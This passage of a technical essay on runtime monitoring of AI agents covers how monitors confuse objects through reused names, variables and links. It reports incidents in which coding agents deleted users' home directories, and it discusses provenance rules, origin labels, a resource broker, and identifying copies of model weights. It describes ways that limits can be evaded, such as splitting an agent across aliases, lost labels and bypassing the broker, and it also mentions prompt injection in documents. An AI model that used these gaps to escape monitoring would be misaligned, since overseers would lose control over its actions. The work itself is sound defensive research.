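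A stranger can take over the name of a published model or software package. A model's address often combines an account name with a model name, as in acme/translator. If the owner deletes the account and the registry lets someone else register acme, the same address leads to whatever the new owner uploads. The rule "load only models that the security team has reviewed" has the same form as P1, so the review of the old model also counts as a review of the new one. An attacker can cause this merge deliberately by looking for deleted accounts whose names still appear in other people's code and registering those names.

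### How monitors for ordinary programs handle object identity

Researchers who monitor ordinary programs dealt with aliases and reused names earlier. *A Story of Parametric Trace Slicing, Garbage and Static Analysis* (Reger, 2017) gives Java examples of both. If a program assigns file1 to file2, both variables refer to the same file object. If it stores one file object in the variable file and then stores a second one there, the variable refers to two objects in turn. Both cases are difficult for an analysis that works from the program's text. A monitor inside the running program avoids these difficulties because it receives a reference to the object instead of the variable's name.

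The monitor still needs a test for whether two references refer to the same object. Java and Python offer two such tests. Reference identity holds if both references lead to the same object in memory, and value equality typically holds if the objects have the same contents. Reger discusses a rule about iterators, the objects a program uses to step through collections such as lists. After changing a collection, a program must not use an iterator it created from that collection earlier. If a monitor compared lists by value, it would treat any two empty lists as the same object, and a change to one could produce a false alarm about an iterator over the other. It could also miss real violations, because adding an element changes a list's value, so the monitor would no longer match it to the list it had stored.

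File paths need the opposite treatment, since a program may build the same path twice as two separate strings. Shen, Yaseen and colleagues (2025) present PyMOP, a Python monitor that uses parametric slicing, in *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*. They tested it with 73 rules about correct library use on 290,133 unit tests from 1,463 projects. One rule forbids a program from checking its permission to use a file and then opening that file as a separate step. PyMOP keeps the checked paths in a Python set, which Python searches by value, so it finds a match if the program uses the same path both times. If the program checks the file under one path and opens it under another, PyMOP misses the violation.

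Reference identity is reliable only while the object exists. When a program can no longer reach an object, the garbage collector frees its memory, and a new object may then occupy the same address. Python's id function, which returns the memory address in the standard implementation, guarantees different results only for objects that exist at the same time. A monitor that stored these addresses would treat old and new objects at the same address as one object, just as a log of process numbers does with processes. Storing ordinary references instead would prevent the garbage collector from ever freeing the monitored objects. The usual solution is a weak reference, which lets the collector free the object and the monitor discard its bindings afterwards.

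Reger notes that monitors also use garbage collection to detect some violations early. If a rule requires a program to close every file it opens, and the collector frees a file object that is still open, the program can no longer comply. He proposes detecting such violations even sooner by analysing the program's code, though he had not implemented the idea. Cloud logs provide no equivalent signal, because anyone with a rented machine's ID and the right permissions can still reach it. The monitor therefore has to wait until the end of the task to report a violation of P2.

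### The HOME deletions of July 2026

In July 2026, users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. One of them, Matt Shumer, wrote that it had deleted almost everything on his Mac, according to an article listed in the AI Incident Database. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, then published an explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces. After investigating "a handful of reports", OpenAI found that the deletions most commonly occurred under these conditions:

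- The user had enabled full access and was running Codex without its sandbox, which restricts what the agent can change, and without auto-review, which checks risky actions.
- The model tried to override the HOME variable to define a temporary directory.
- The model then deleted HOME by mistake.

HOME is an environment variable, a named value that a program passes to the programs it starts. It normally contains the path of the user's home directory. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes it as a temporary directory variable, but the usual variable for that is TMPDIR. In other retellings, the model successfully changes HOME before the deletion. Sottiaux said only that the model "attempts to override" the variable, which leaves open whether the new value took effect.

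One possible explanation is that the new value never reached the command that did the deleting. A change to an environment variable applies only in the shell that makes it, the program that interprets commands, and in programs that this shell starts afterwards. Some coding agents start a fresh shell for each command. With such an agent, the following two commands would be enough:

```
first command     export HOME=$(mktemp -d)
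second command    rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first command creates a temporary directory and stores its path in HOME. The second deletes the directory at the path in HOME and everything inside it. If both commands run in one shell, the second deletes the temporary directory. If the same commands run in separate shells, the second shell starts with the original value of HOME, so the second command deletes the user's real home directory.

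A monitor that reads only this text records created(a,$HOME) followed by deleted(a,$HOME), so the deletion satisfies P1. The temporary directory and the real home directory both appear in the log as $HOME, so the monitor treats them as one object. If the log recorded the paths that the commands reached, it would contain created(a,/tmp/t1) followed by deleted(a,/home/kim). The monitor would then report the loss of the home directory under P1 and, later, the temporary directory that the agent left behind under P2.

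The text of a command does not reliably identify its target, because the computer resolves the target in several stages. The shell replaces each variable with its value. The operating system then interprets a relative path from the current directory and follows any symbolic links among the folders in the path. The variables' values, the current directory and the links may all be missing from the command's text, but together they determine which files a deletion command removes.

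Willison (2025) quotes a Claude Code command that listed three project folders for deletion and then "~/", which the shell expands to the user's home directory. A monitor that protected /Users/kim by comparing strings would not have matched this argument, because "~/" and "/Users/kim" are different names for the same directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a merge. Claude had written a test to confirm that a cleanup script would refuse to delete the home directory. The test correctly classed the directory as dangerous, but the cleanup step after the test used the same variable name and deleted the directory.

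Sometimes a command does not name its target. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a Windows user asked Codex to audit records of earlier sessions, and the Bash shell ran part of a record as code. That part came from Codex's own safety instructions and included a command that deleted the user's home directory. A monitor that checked only the command to open the record would have found no deletion there.

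Sottiaux's explanation probably doesn't cover every report from July. He described the most common case, and Techzine also mentions the deletion of entire production databases, which the HOME mistake could explain only if the databases were stored in the home directory. OpenAI later told Codex not to reuse system variables for temporary directories, according to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. OpenAI also added automated checks for risky deletions and more safety training. Using separate variable names prevents this merge but doesn't help with links or reused numbers.

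### Resolving the name and acting on the same object

A more general repair is to record the object that an action reaches. The program that does this has to run where the action takes place, such as in the operating system or the cloud provider's interface. For each action, it carries out four steps:

1. Resolve the name immediately before the action, using the current variables, directory and links.
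2. Log the object's permanent ID next to its readable name. The monitor compares the IDs, and people who read the log can use the names.
3. Check the rule against the ID before the action runs.
4. Perform the action on the object with that ID, so that a change to the name after step 3 has no effect.

The timing of step 1 matters because a name resolved when the model first proposes the command may no longer refer to the same object when the command runs. After a deletion, the program can no longer look up the object.

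Some coding tools already carry out part of this procedure. According to OpenAI's documentation, the Codex sandbox makes a project's .git folder, which holds its version history, read-only. If .git is instead a file that points to a folder elsewhere, the sandbox makes that folder read-only as well. *The blast radius principle* (2026) describes a function that resolves a path before a deletion and confirms that it lies inside an approved folder. This catches links that lead out of the folder, but if the caller approves the whole home directory, almost every deletion inside it passes. The check also considers only a file's location. P1 depends on who created the file, so checking it requires the permanent ID and a creation record.

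The function also checks the path before the deletion happens, which creates a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Shen and colleagues explain that an attacker can replace a file with a symbolic link between the check and the use. PyMOP helped them find an example in mycli, a MySQL client, which checked that it could read a password file and then opened it. Their fix, which the developers accepted, removes the separate check. The program opens the file and handles the error if that fails, so the operating system checks the permission as part of opening the file.

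P4 can use the same approach. The sending program opens the file once and gets a handle, a reference that stays attached to the opened file even if someone renames it or redirects a link. The program uses this handle both to look up the file's ID and secret mark and to send the contents. Someone could still change the contents between the check and the transfer, so if the secret mark depends on the contents, the program should read them into memory, check that copy and send it.

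For other objects, the best method depends on what the system allows.

| Object | Permanent ID to log | How to act on that object |
|---|---|---|
| Linux process | machine, start-up of that machine, process number and start time | use a pidfd, a handle that stays attached to one process |
| Kubernetes object | cluster and UID | include the UID in the deletion request, which fails if the name now belongs to another object |
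| AWS virtual machine | instance ID | use the instance ID in the request |
| Published model or package | hash of the exact version | download the version with that hash |
| Linux file | file system, inode number and generation number, where available | use an open handle for reading; deletion still requires a name |

The generation number distinguishes successive files that have the same inode number, but not every file system provides one. Deletion is harder to make safe because the ordinary Linux operation removes a name from a folder, and another process with access to the folder can put a different file under that name just before the deletion. A cleanup program can move the file into a private folder, check its ID there, and then delete it if the ID matches or move it back if it does not.

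Monitoring this way requires at least one extra lookup per action, and the agent has to wait for the monitor's verdict before it can act. The operator also needs enough access to install the logging program below the agent's own tools. Deleting a folder can require many more lookups, because one command may affect thousands of objects. In the junction case, a complete log would have needed about 55,550 deletion events, and the program would have had to check each file without following junctions into the live folders. Older logs that contain only names usually remain ambiguous, because the links and variables have changed since the logs were written.

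Some objects have no permanent ID that the monitor can use. A storage bucket in Amazon S3, for example, has an address based on its name, and another customer may be able to take that name after the owner deletes the bucket. A request can include the expected owner's account number so that it fails if the bucket belongs to someone else. But this check doesn't distinguish an old bucket from a new one in the same account. To tell them apart, the logging program can add the creation time or its own counter to the name, provided it observes every creation.

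If the log contains only names, a stricter version of P1 can still catch some reuse:

```
ALWAYS ∀m. deleted(a,m) →
    ((¬∃b. b ≠ a ∧ created(b,m)) SINCE created(a,m))
```

This version adds the condition that nobody else has created anything under the name since the agent did. If agent a creates m1, somebody deletes it, and agent b creates a new m1, the monitor reports a violation when a deletes the second machine. The stricter rule works only if the log includes b's creation event, and it doesn't distinguish between two machines that are both named m1 at the same time.

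## Objects created through other services

A permanent ID shows which machine an event concerns, but not who caused that machine to exist. Agents often create things indirectly, by calling one service that calls another, and the log then lists the last service in the chain as the creator. The creator field correctly records who made the call, but not the true origin, which P1 to P3 depend on.

### Ten machines from one commit

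Suppose agent a commits a configuration file, c1, to the company's code repository. The commit triggers a build service, which runs the file as job r1. The job sends a template, t1, to a template service, which creates every cloud resource the template lists, in this case ten machines. Later the agent deletes one of the machines directly and finishes its task.

```
position 1        committed(a, c1)
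position 2        started(build, r1)
position 3        submitted(build, t1)
positions 4–13    created(template, m1), …, created(template, m10)
position 14       deleted(a, m1)
position 15       end
```

| Rule | What the monitor finds | Report | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | no created(a,m1) before the deletion | violation, m = m1 | a deleted a machine that existed because of its own commit |
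| P2 | no machine for which alive(m) holds | none | nine of the agent's machines are still running |
| P3 | a count of 0 throughout | none | the agent passed its limit of three at position 7 |

The agent triggers an alarm by cleaning up one machine, but not by leaving the other nine running. A missing creation record would cause the same errors, but here the log contains all ten creations.

Other agents and people also use the template service, so counting every machine it creates as agent a's would wrongly attribute their machines to a, just as forged creations would.

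Deletions need the same correction as creations. A careful agent might clean up by committing a second file that lists no machines, after which the template service deletes all ten. If the operator has corrected only the creation events, the log attributes ten creations and no deletions to a, so P2 raises ten false alarms. An agent could also delete a colleague's machine by removing it from a shared template. The log would attribute the deletion to the template service, so P1 would not detect it.

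### Making the call and causing the object to exist

"Created" can mean that an agent made the creating call or that it caused the object to exist. Some rules are about the call, such as a rule that only the template service may request machines from the cloud provider. P1 to P3 are about the cause, because they are meant to protect other people's machines and to limit what the agent runs and leaves behind. A log used to check both kinds of rule needs one field for what made the call and another for what caused the object to exist.

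The monitor can read the caller from a single event, whereas the cause depends on a chain of events:

```
caused(a,m)  :=  there are events e0, e1, …, en such that
                 a performed e0,
                 each event directly triggered the next, and
                 en created m
```

The chain for m1 has three links: from the commit to the build job, from the build job to the template submission, and from the template submission to m1's creation.

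A specification needs a rule for which triggers count as links in the causal chain. A user asked the agent to do the work, a colleague may have approved the commit, and an engineer wrote the build script years earlier. If all of them count, almost every machine will have many people among its causes. For P1 to P3, it seems reasonable to start the chain at the agent's own action and record a human approval as an additional cause, so that the approval doesn't release the agent from cleaning up.

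### Why a fixed first-order rule cannot follow every chain

The transitive closure of "directly triggered" relates any two events joined by a chain of triggers. A first-order rule can follow three links by giving each event in the chain its own variable, but it fails if the build job starts a second build job, because the chain then has four links. Cases for four or five links can be added, but each such rule still covers chains only up to a fixed length.

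No first-order formula can define caused(a,m) for traces of any length, even if it may refer to the order of events. Suppose the jobs of two agents, a and b, pass through a series of stages with two machines each, and at each stage the jobs either stay on their own side or swap sides. Whether the final output on the left came from a depends on whether the number of swaps was even. A formula for caused(a,m) would therefore have to distinguish even numbers from odd ones in traces of any length, which is impossible in first-order logic.

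Kekatos and colleagues prove a closely related limit for MFOTL in their work on monitors for military decision-support agents. Their rule forbids any series of open channels through which a casualty record could reach an unauthorised network. They show that no single MFOTL formula can express this rule for location graphs of unbounded size, because the temporal operators range over moments in time and do not add transitive closure over the graph. The result does not apply to temporal logics with recursion or fixpoints.

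They also concede that the theorem matters little in practice for a small graph known in advance, because a formula can list all the possible paths. A changing graph is harder to handle, because the list goes out of date when an agent opens a new channel. A formula can refer to the current links instead, but its author must still set a maximum size for the graph.

Some systems fix the graph in advance. In *MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026), a specification lists every agent, tool and permitted delegation before the run. The runtime blocks any delegation that isn't listed and records every one that takes place. A fixed formula is enough for agents inside such a system. The coding agent's build service doesn't fix the graph in advance, because a committed file can start further jobs and make the chain longer than the rule's author expected.

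### Recursive rules over a dependency graph

One solution is to write the rule in a language that has recursion. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog, a database language in which a rule may refer to its own conclusions. Their system, FORGE, had the name PCAS (Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems) in an earlier version. Four Datalog rules are enough to express P1 with the causal meaning of "created":

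```
CausedBy(e, a)  :- Actor(e, a).
CausedBy(e, a)  :- DependsOn(e, d), CausedBy(d, a).
Made(m, a)      :- Creates(e, m), CausedBy(e, a).
Deny(e)         :- Deletes(e, m), Actor(e, a), not Made(m, a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first rule attributes every event to whoever performed it. The second also attributes an event to everyone who caused an event it depends on. In the example, the engine derives that `a` caused the commit, then the build job, then the template submission, and then the creation of `m1`. It repeats the rules until they yield nothing new, which must happen because the log is finite. It then applies the last rule, derives that `a` made `m1`, and allows the deletion.

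FORGE builds the dependency graph while the agents run. Instrumentation at each call to a language model or a tool records the new event and the earlier events it depends on. A model's message depends on every message in the history that the model received, and a tool's result depends on the message that started the call. When an agent attempts an action, FORGE holds the action until the engine has received its whole causal history. FORGE then adds facts about the action and the agent's authenticated identity, and evaluates the policy. A derived denial blocks the action even if another rule allows it.

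Palumbo and colleagues use provenance tracking mainly to stop leaks. One policy blocks an email to an outside address if it depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file, however many steps separate them from the email. In five trials with GPT-4.1-mini, an attack planted in a document succeeded every time against an agent whose prompt forbade leaks, and never against the same agent under FORGE. On AgentDojo, adding the provenance policy to a prompting defence reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. With a competing information-flow policy, they completed only 33.2%.

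FORGE's overhead depends on the task. In simulated customer service, its monitor took less than a millisecond to authorise a typical call, and the median task took at most 7% longer. In the tests with planted documents, running time rose by 35% to 104%. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites the earlier result for PCAS, an increase in policy compliance from 48% to 93% across frontier models. These are good results for enforcing policy with recursive rules, but the main experiments cover leaks, access rights and business rules. They do not test whether the rules can identify who created a machine through a chain of cloud services.

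When we apply the method to P1, recursion can follow only recorded links. FORGE's guarantee holds only if the instrumentation covers every site that produces a relevant event. If it covers the agent's tools but not the build and template services, the graph ends at the commit, and the recursive rules derive no more than P1 did.

The second concerns extra links. FORGE records that one event *may* depend on another, and Palumbo and colleagues regard extra links as a safe error because they can only lead to stronger blocking. That is right for the email policy, where a dependency counts against the action. In P1, however, a dependency justifies the action, so an extra link can wrongly attribute a colleague's machine to the agent and hide a violation. An extra link can also hide a violation of a rule that blocks a call unless its history contains an approval.

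Shared services are likely to produce unnecessary links. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* gives a general definition that orders all events produced by one entity. If we treat the template service as one entity, every machine it creates after the agent's ten comes later in that order and may depend on the agent's commit. This problem is called dependency explosion, in which nearly everything appears to depend on everything before it. The service's log should therefore link each creation to the request that triggered it, not to the service's earlier actions.

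*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also turns an agent's trace into a Datalog graph but assigns probabilities to the initial facts. This could suit a link that is inferred from the log rather than recorded in it, such as one between a commit and a build that started a few seconds later.

### Origin labels

An alternative is to keep the first-order monitor and have the services do the work. When the agent starts an action, its request receives an origin label, which identifies the agent and its task. Every service copies the label from the request it receives to the requests it sends, and the last service writes it into the creation event. If events have the form created(caller, machine, origin), and deletions likewise, the rules need only small changes:

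```
alive(m)  :=  (¬∃x. deleted(x,m,a)) SINCE (∃y. created(y,m,a))

P1   ALWAYS ∀m. (∃x. deleted(x,m,a)) → ONCE ∃y. created(y,m,a)
```

The ten creation events are now created(template,m1,a) to created(template,m10,a), and P1, P2 and P3 all give correct verdicts. P1 accepts the deletion of m1, P3 reports a violation when the fourth machine appears at position 7, and P2 reports m2 to m10 at the end.

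An equality test is enough because each service carries out one step of the recursion. If the label is correct when a request reaches a service, it is correct when the service passes the request on, and so at the end of a chain of any length. The monitor doesn't have to store the graph or count the services.

The disadvantage is that if one service fails to pass on the label, everything created downstream of it loses the label too. A label also holds less information than a graph. If a build combines commits from agents a and b, its machines need both labels, and the equality test becomes a test of whether a is among them. Under P3, the machines then count against both agents. To find out which commit added the tenth machine, an investigator has to check the build records.

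### Where labels get lost

Labels are often lost in queues. A service may receive a label in the header of a web request but put only the request's body into the queue, so the worker that picks up the message doesn't get the label. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for tracing requests across services, can carry the label, but the sending program has to copy it into the message and the worker has to read it out. A worker that combines several messages into one call also has to keep their labels separate.

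A scheduled job has no incoming request to copy a label from. If the build service runs at 2 a.m. every night and uses whatever configuration it finds, the immediate trigger for the ten machines is the clock. By then, the agent's commit may be hours old and its task may be finished. To preserve the origin, the repository or the build service has to store the label with the configuration, and the job has to read it from there.

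Services that maintain a fixed number of machines cause a further problem for P2. An AWS Auto Scaling group, for example, replaces machines that fail or disappear. An agent that sets up a group of ten and then deletes all ten machines complies with P2 at the end of its task, but the group soon starts ten more. Even perfect labels on the machines don't help, because the new machines appear after the monitor's verdict. The rule has to require the agent to delete the group itself.

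Shared service accounts remove the distinction between agents. If the build service uses one account for every job, the cloud provider's log contains the same account name for machines that come from agent a, agent b and a human developer. This merges the actors, not the machines. The build service can avoid this by obtaining separate temporary credentials for each job that include the task's name.

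### What cloud records preserve

Cloud providers already record parts of the chain, though no field covers all of it.

| Field | What it preserves | Where the chain can break |
|---|---|---|
| AWS source identity | a name chosen when a user or program takes on a role (a set of temporary permissions), which stays in place if the session moves on to further roles | a service that takes on its own role normally starts a new session without the name |
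| AWS "invoked by" field | the service that made a call on a user's behalf, next to the user's identity | if the service acts under its own role, the log contains that role instead of the user |
| AWS CloudFormation tags | the ID of the stack, meaning the set of resources that one template produced | the tag doesn't contain the agent or job that submitted the template |
| Kubernetes owner reference | the type, name and UID of the object that manages this one | the references end at an object, not at a person or agent |
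| Google Cloud delegation information | the accounts through which a caller obtained a service account's identity | a program on a machine with an attached service account appears under that account |

Owner references also record what manages an object rather than what created it. A Kubernetes controller that keeps several copies of a program running can adopt an existing copy if its labels match and nothing else controls it. The copy's owner reference then points to the controller, although somebody else created the copy. A rule like P1 that relied on owner references would treat whoever set up the controller as the adopted copy's creator.

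Most of these fields record a single link, so an investigator has to join them. For machine m1, the CloudFormation tag identifies the stack, the provider's log links the stack to the role session that submitted the template, and the build service's own records link that session to job r1 and the commit. These links again form a path through a graph, and the path depends on the build service using a different session for each job.

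The operator of the build service can also use the available fields as an origin label. For each job, the service sets the source identity to the agent's task and tags the stack with the same value. CloudFormation copies stack tags to the resources that support tags, including machines. The monitor can then read the origin from the machine itself, as long as the agent has no permission to write or change the tag.

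### Checking what a service returned

An operator can know that an agent caused a machine to exist without knowing what the machine can do. AWS requires one permission to launch a machine and another to give it a particular role, and Google Cloud has a similar requirement for attaching a service account. The same creation call can therefore produce a nearly harmless machine or a very powerful one. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a general method for deciding whether an agent may use what it has acquired.

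Transaction records alone are provably not enough for a monitor to enforce an agent's limits on the resources it acquires. Suppose the monitor receives only the caller, the service address, the price, the permitted scope, the user's mandate, the declared item and the receipt. Two acquisitions can match on all of these and still yield resources with different powers, only one of which the agent's limits allow. Because the monitor gives the same answer for identical records, it must either accept both acquisitions and let through the forbidden resource, or refuse both and block the permitted one.

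In their example, a task may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The payment, order and delivery receipt are all valid, but the provider returns an administrator credential with access to outside networks. The argument also applies to origins. If two runs produce the same log but *a* caused the machine to exist in only one of them, no monitor of that log can be right about both.

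In another example, an agent is allowed one active worker, but each of its four aliases enrols a free one. A budget monitor detects no spending, and a version of P3 that counts workers separately for each alias never counts more than one. Here the log splits the agent, rather than the machine, into several identities. Zhu and Wang count all four workers against the same canonical identity, so the second enrolment exceeds the limit. They also keep one total for all grants (signed permissions to acquire resources) from the same issuer to the same controller under the same policy version, so an agent cannot restart the count by obtaining a new grant.

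Their method puts a broker, a trusted program, between the agent and the provider. An acquisition passes through six steps.

1. Propose: the broker checks whether the agent may request this kind of resource.
2. Reserve: it sets aside the money or quota that the request will use.
3. Dispatch: it stores the request and sends it with a key derived from the original grant. The provider has to return the same key with its receipt.
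4. Quarantine: the broker holds the returned machine or credential where the agent cannot use it.
5. Resolve: it asks the provider what the resource can do. If it can't establish some property, it assumes a proven upper limit or refuses.
6. Activate: it checks these powers together with everything the agent already holds. If they fit the limits, the agent receives a handle through which it can use the resource.

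The key in step 3 works as an origin label that the provider must return. Step 6 checks the current state again before the activation takes effect, which prevents a change between check and use. Each later use that matters for security also needs a single-use permit. If one request returns several resources, the broker activates them individually. With the ten machines and a limit of three, it could activate three and keep the fourth in quarantine. A refund does not make room for another resource, because the agent may still hold a working credential. Room opens only when the broker has withdrawn the authority or has proof that the resource is no longer usable.

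Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties, including one that an agent cannot evade the limits by splitting an acquisition among aliases or orders. The proofs rest on eleven assumptions, two of which are directly relevant here. Complete mediation requires every acquisition, every returned resource and every protected use to pass through the broker. Canonical identity requires every alias of an agent or resource to resolve to one authoritative identity, and the broker refuses if it can't tell which. The method therefore relies on someone else to establish that four aliases belong to one agent.

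The commit in the running example would probably bypass the broker. The two adapters that Zhu and Wang tested cover structured tool calls in the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI, but not general shell commands or direct network access. If the agent commits its file from a shell, the broker has no acquisition to check. The company would have to place the broker in front of the template service, so that every request for machines passes through the broker, whoever started the chain.

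### The tests and the audit

Zhu and Wang tested the method on 60 constructed traces with 810 events in total. The traces cover five kinds of resource, with four harmless and eight unsafe traces for each. The reference program accepted all 20 harmless traces and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, and a separately written checker gave the same results. The checker's results also matched on 40 further traces that test implementation details, and it rejected all 89 traces in which Zhu and Wang had tampered with the records.

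Components of Codex and Gemini CLI then completed all 54 planned calls to a local test server. In a further experiment, 18 of these calls continued towards starting a Docker container on the local computer. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised request to start a container.

The authors wrote all of these cases and fixed the expected results in advance. No language model chose the calls, no cloud provider took part, and only five of the 40 unsafe traces involve splitting by alias or order. The tests are good evidence that the programs implement the rules as written, but they don't show how often a real provider would return enough information for step 5, or whether an agent looking for a way around the broker would find one.

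In a separate audit, Zhu and Wang checked 32 published structures, such as message formats and task descriptions, for the 39 fields that an activation decision requires. The structures came from four agent and commerce protocols and from RepliBench, a benchmark of the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself. Of the 1,248 combinations of structure and field, 11 were available in authenticated form, six required a separate signed record, one could be observed independently, and the remaining 1,230 were unavailable. No structure supplied all 39 fields, and neither did the combined structures for any one kind of resource.

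The zero is less serious than it looks, because nobody designed these formats for this purpose and many of the fields could never appear in them. In the more detailed study of AP2, a payment protocol for agents, the broker derives 18 of the 39 fields itself, and another 13 have to come from the provider. The 13 are the more serious gap for an operator, because a broker can calculate how many workers an agent already has, but only the cloud provider can report which role a new machine received.

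## Copies of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in one or more ordinary files. They fit the idea of an object less well than machines do, because a copy of the weights is as good as the original, whereas two machines from the same template each have their own disk and running programs. If an agent copies the weights of model M to another folder and someone then deletes the original file, M still exists in full. But the copy has a new path and a new inode number, so it appears as a new object in a log that uses either as the identifier.

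The trace may not show that copying took place. A program can copy a file by reading it and writing the same contents elsewhere. The log then contains read(a,f) and wrote(a,g), the same kinds of entries it contains when an agent reads a dataset and writes a report.

Suppose the company in the running example has the rule "every running copy of model M is registered". In MFOTL, this could be

```
ALWAYS ∀p. ∀w. (loaded(p,w) ∧ ONCE copy(w,M)) → ONCE registered(p)
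```

loaded(p,w) records that process p loaded the weights w into memory, and copy(w,M) records that somebody has classed w as a copy of M. The process needs its own ID, which the operating system can supply. If the registry lists files instead of processes, one registration covers every process that loads the file, and this merge hides violations. Establishing copy(w,M) is harder. A match on it counts towards a violation, as the secret mark does in P4, so the monitor misses any running copy that nobody has classed as a copy.

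### Four criteria and five cases

Whoever writes the rule has at least four criteria to choose from.

- Same bytes: the files are identical.
- Same parameters up to a transformation: a permitted operation, such as reordering the contents of the file, turns one set of numbers into the other.
- Descent from the same training run: w began as M's weights, however much somebody changed them later.
- Similar behaviour: the two models give much the same answers.

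The table applies these criteria to an exact copy and to four common ways of making a new model from M. Format conversion stores the same weights in a different file layout. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer bits so the model needs less memory. Fine-tuning continues training M on new data. Distillation trains a separate model, the student, on M's outputs.

| Case | Same bytes | Same parameters up to a transformation | Same training run | Similar behaviour |
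|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Format conversion | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Quantisation | no | only if rounding is permitted | yes | usually |
| Fine-tuning | no | no | yes | depends on the new training |
| Distillation | no | no | no | usually, on what the student learned |

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 35 GB at 4 bits, though real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also store scaling factors. The two files have different hashes, and nobody can recover the larger file from the smaller one, because rounding gives many different numbers the same 4-bit code. But the model usually gives much the same answers with either file, and most people would call a process that runs the smaller one a running copy of the model. A monitor that only counts files with identical bytes as copies would not report that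 process.

The right criterion depends on the purpose of the rule. If the company wants to withdraw M because of a dangerous flaw, fine-tuned versions should count, since they may have inherited it. If it only wants to know which of its released files are in use, checking for identical bytes is enough.

The criteria also differ in whether they allow a canonical identifier, a single value that all copies of M share. Monitors match by equality, which is transitive: if u equals v and v equals w, then u equals w. "Same bytes" is also transitive, as is "same parameters" if every permitted transformation is reversible. Similar behaviour is not transitive, because if similar means giving the same answer to at least 60% of prompts, u and v may agree on 70% and v and w on 70%, but u and w on only 45%. Descent does not allow a canonical identifier either once a model can have two parents, as when an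 engineer builds one from layers of two unrelated models. For similar behaviour and descent, the log therefore needs a relation such as copy(w,M), decided separately for each pair.

### Hashes and signed manifests

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short number, its digest. Identical files always have the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. If weights are identified in the log by their digests, an exact copy has the same identifier as the original, regardless of its location or name.

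A signature adds the publisher's identity. In Sigstore, a widely used signing system, the publisher's software computes the digest and signs it, and a public log helps others verify the signature. *Sentry* (2025) adapts Sigstore for machine learning. The OpenSSF Model Signing format covers a whole model directory by signing a list of its files' hashes. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but enforcing signature verification when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. A company that relies on signatures for its registry therefore has to make its servers verify them before loading a model.

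Signatures on the original weights don't cover the quantised files that many people run. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 200 repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for models. These were the most-downloaded repositories that offer files in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. Two had no weight file. None of the other 198 recorded the software environment that produced the quantised file, so nobody could rebuild it from the recorded inputs alone and compare the bytes. The source weights and calibration data were available in principle for 148 of the 198.

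The environment matters because quantisation includes a search. The program divides the weights into blocks and picks a scale for each block that keeps the rounding error small. Some processors calculate a·b + c with one rounding step instead of two, which can change the choice when two scales are nearly tied. Liu and Tsai quantised the same file on two kinds of computer with default settings, and the results differed for three of the four quantisation types they tried. All four matched after they turned off the combined calculation with a compiler setting. They compared quality in one case, and the two versions scored almost the same on a standard measure of text prediction (10.750 and 10.744). Two people can therefore quantise M honestly and get files with different hashes and nearly identical behaviour.

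They then tried to rebuild eight published files from four repositories. Using only the details on the model pages, they reproduced none of the four 4-bit files. When they added the compiler setting and the publisher's choice of precision for each part of the model, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an x86 computer and five on an ARM computer. Two of the ARM failures differed only in how the computer stored blocks that consist entirely of zeros, so the bytes differed even though the numbers were equal. Similarly, a newer version of the format conversion program reproduced the numbers exactly but wrote different descriptive data into the file, which changes the hash of the whole file.

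A monitor that uses "same parameters" can avoid mismatches caused by file order or descriptive data by hashing only the numbers, in a fixed order. For quantised files, Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever quantises a model sign a manifest with the hash of the source weights, the settings, the calibration data, the environment and the other components. Anyone with the source weights and the calibration data can then repeat the process and compare the result. The calibration data has to come from the publisher, because when Liu and Tsai tried to recompute it for one model, 141 of the 335 parts of the quantised file changed.

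Inside a company, the conversion program can record the digests of its input and output, and the monitor can follow these links back to M with the recursive rules described earlier. Fine-tuning programs need to record the same links. Many fine-tuned models consist of the original weights plus a small adapter file with the changes, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the measurement must cover both and preserve the link between them. An auditor who finds an unfamiliar file on someone else's server has no such records and has to examine the weights.

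### Tests of common descent

A model's weights start as random numbers, and traces of them survive training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these traces to test whether two models started from independent random weights. The test treats only the starting weights as random, so two models with independent starts count as independent even if one was distilled from the other or both were trained on the same data.

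Their main test needs the weights of both models and the same architecture. A language model contains a series of blocks, and each block has thousands of hidden units, which are small calculations with their own row of weights. The order of the units has no effect on the model's output. Two independently trained models may both have a unit that does a certain job, but there is no reason for it to be number 17 in both. A fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's order. The test has four steps for each block, followed by one for the whole model:

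1. Take the matrix of weights with one row per hidden unit from each model.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every row in one matrix with every row in the other. This measures how closely two rows point in the same direction.
3. Pair the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the paired row numbers. It is close to 1 if unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, and close to 0 if the pairing is random.
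5. Convert each correlation into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent, and combine the p-values from all blocks.

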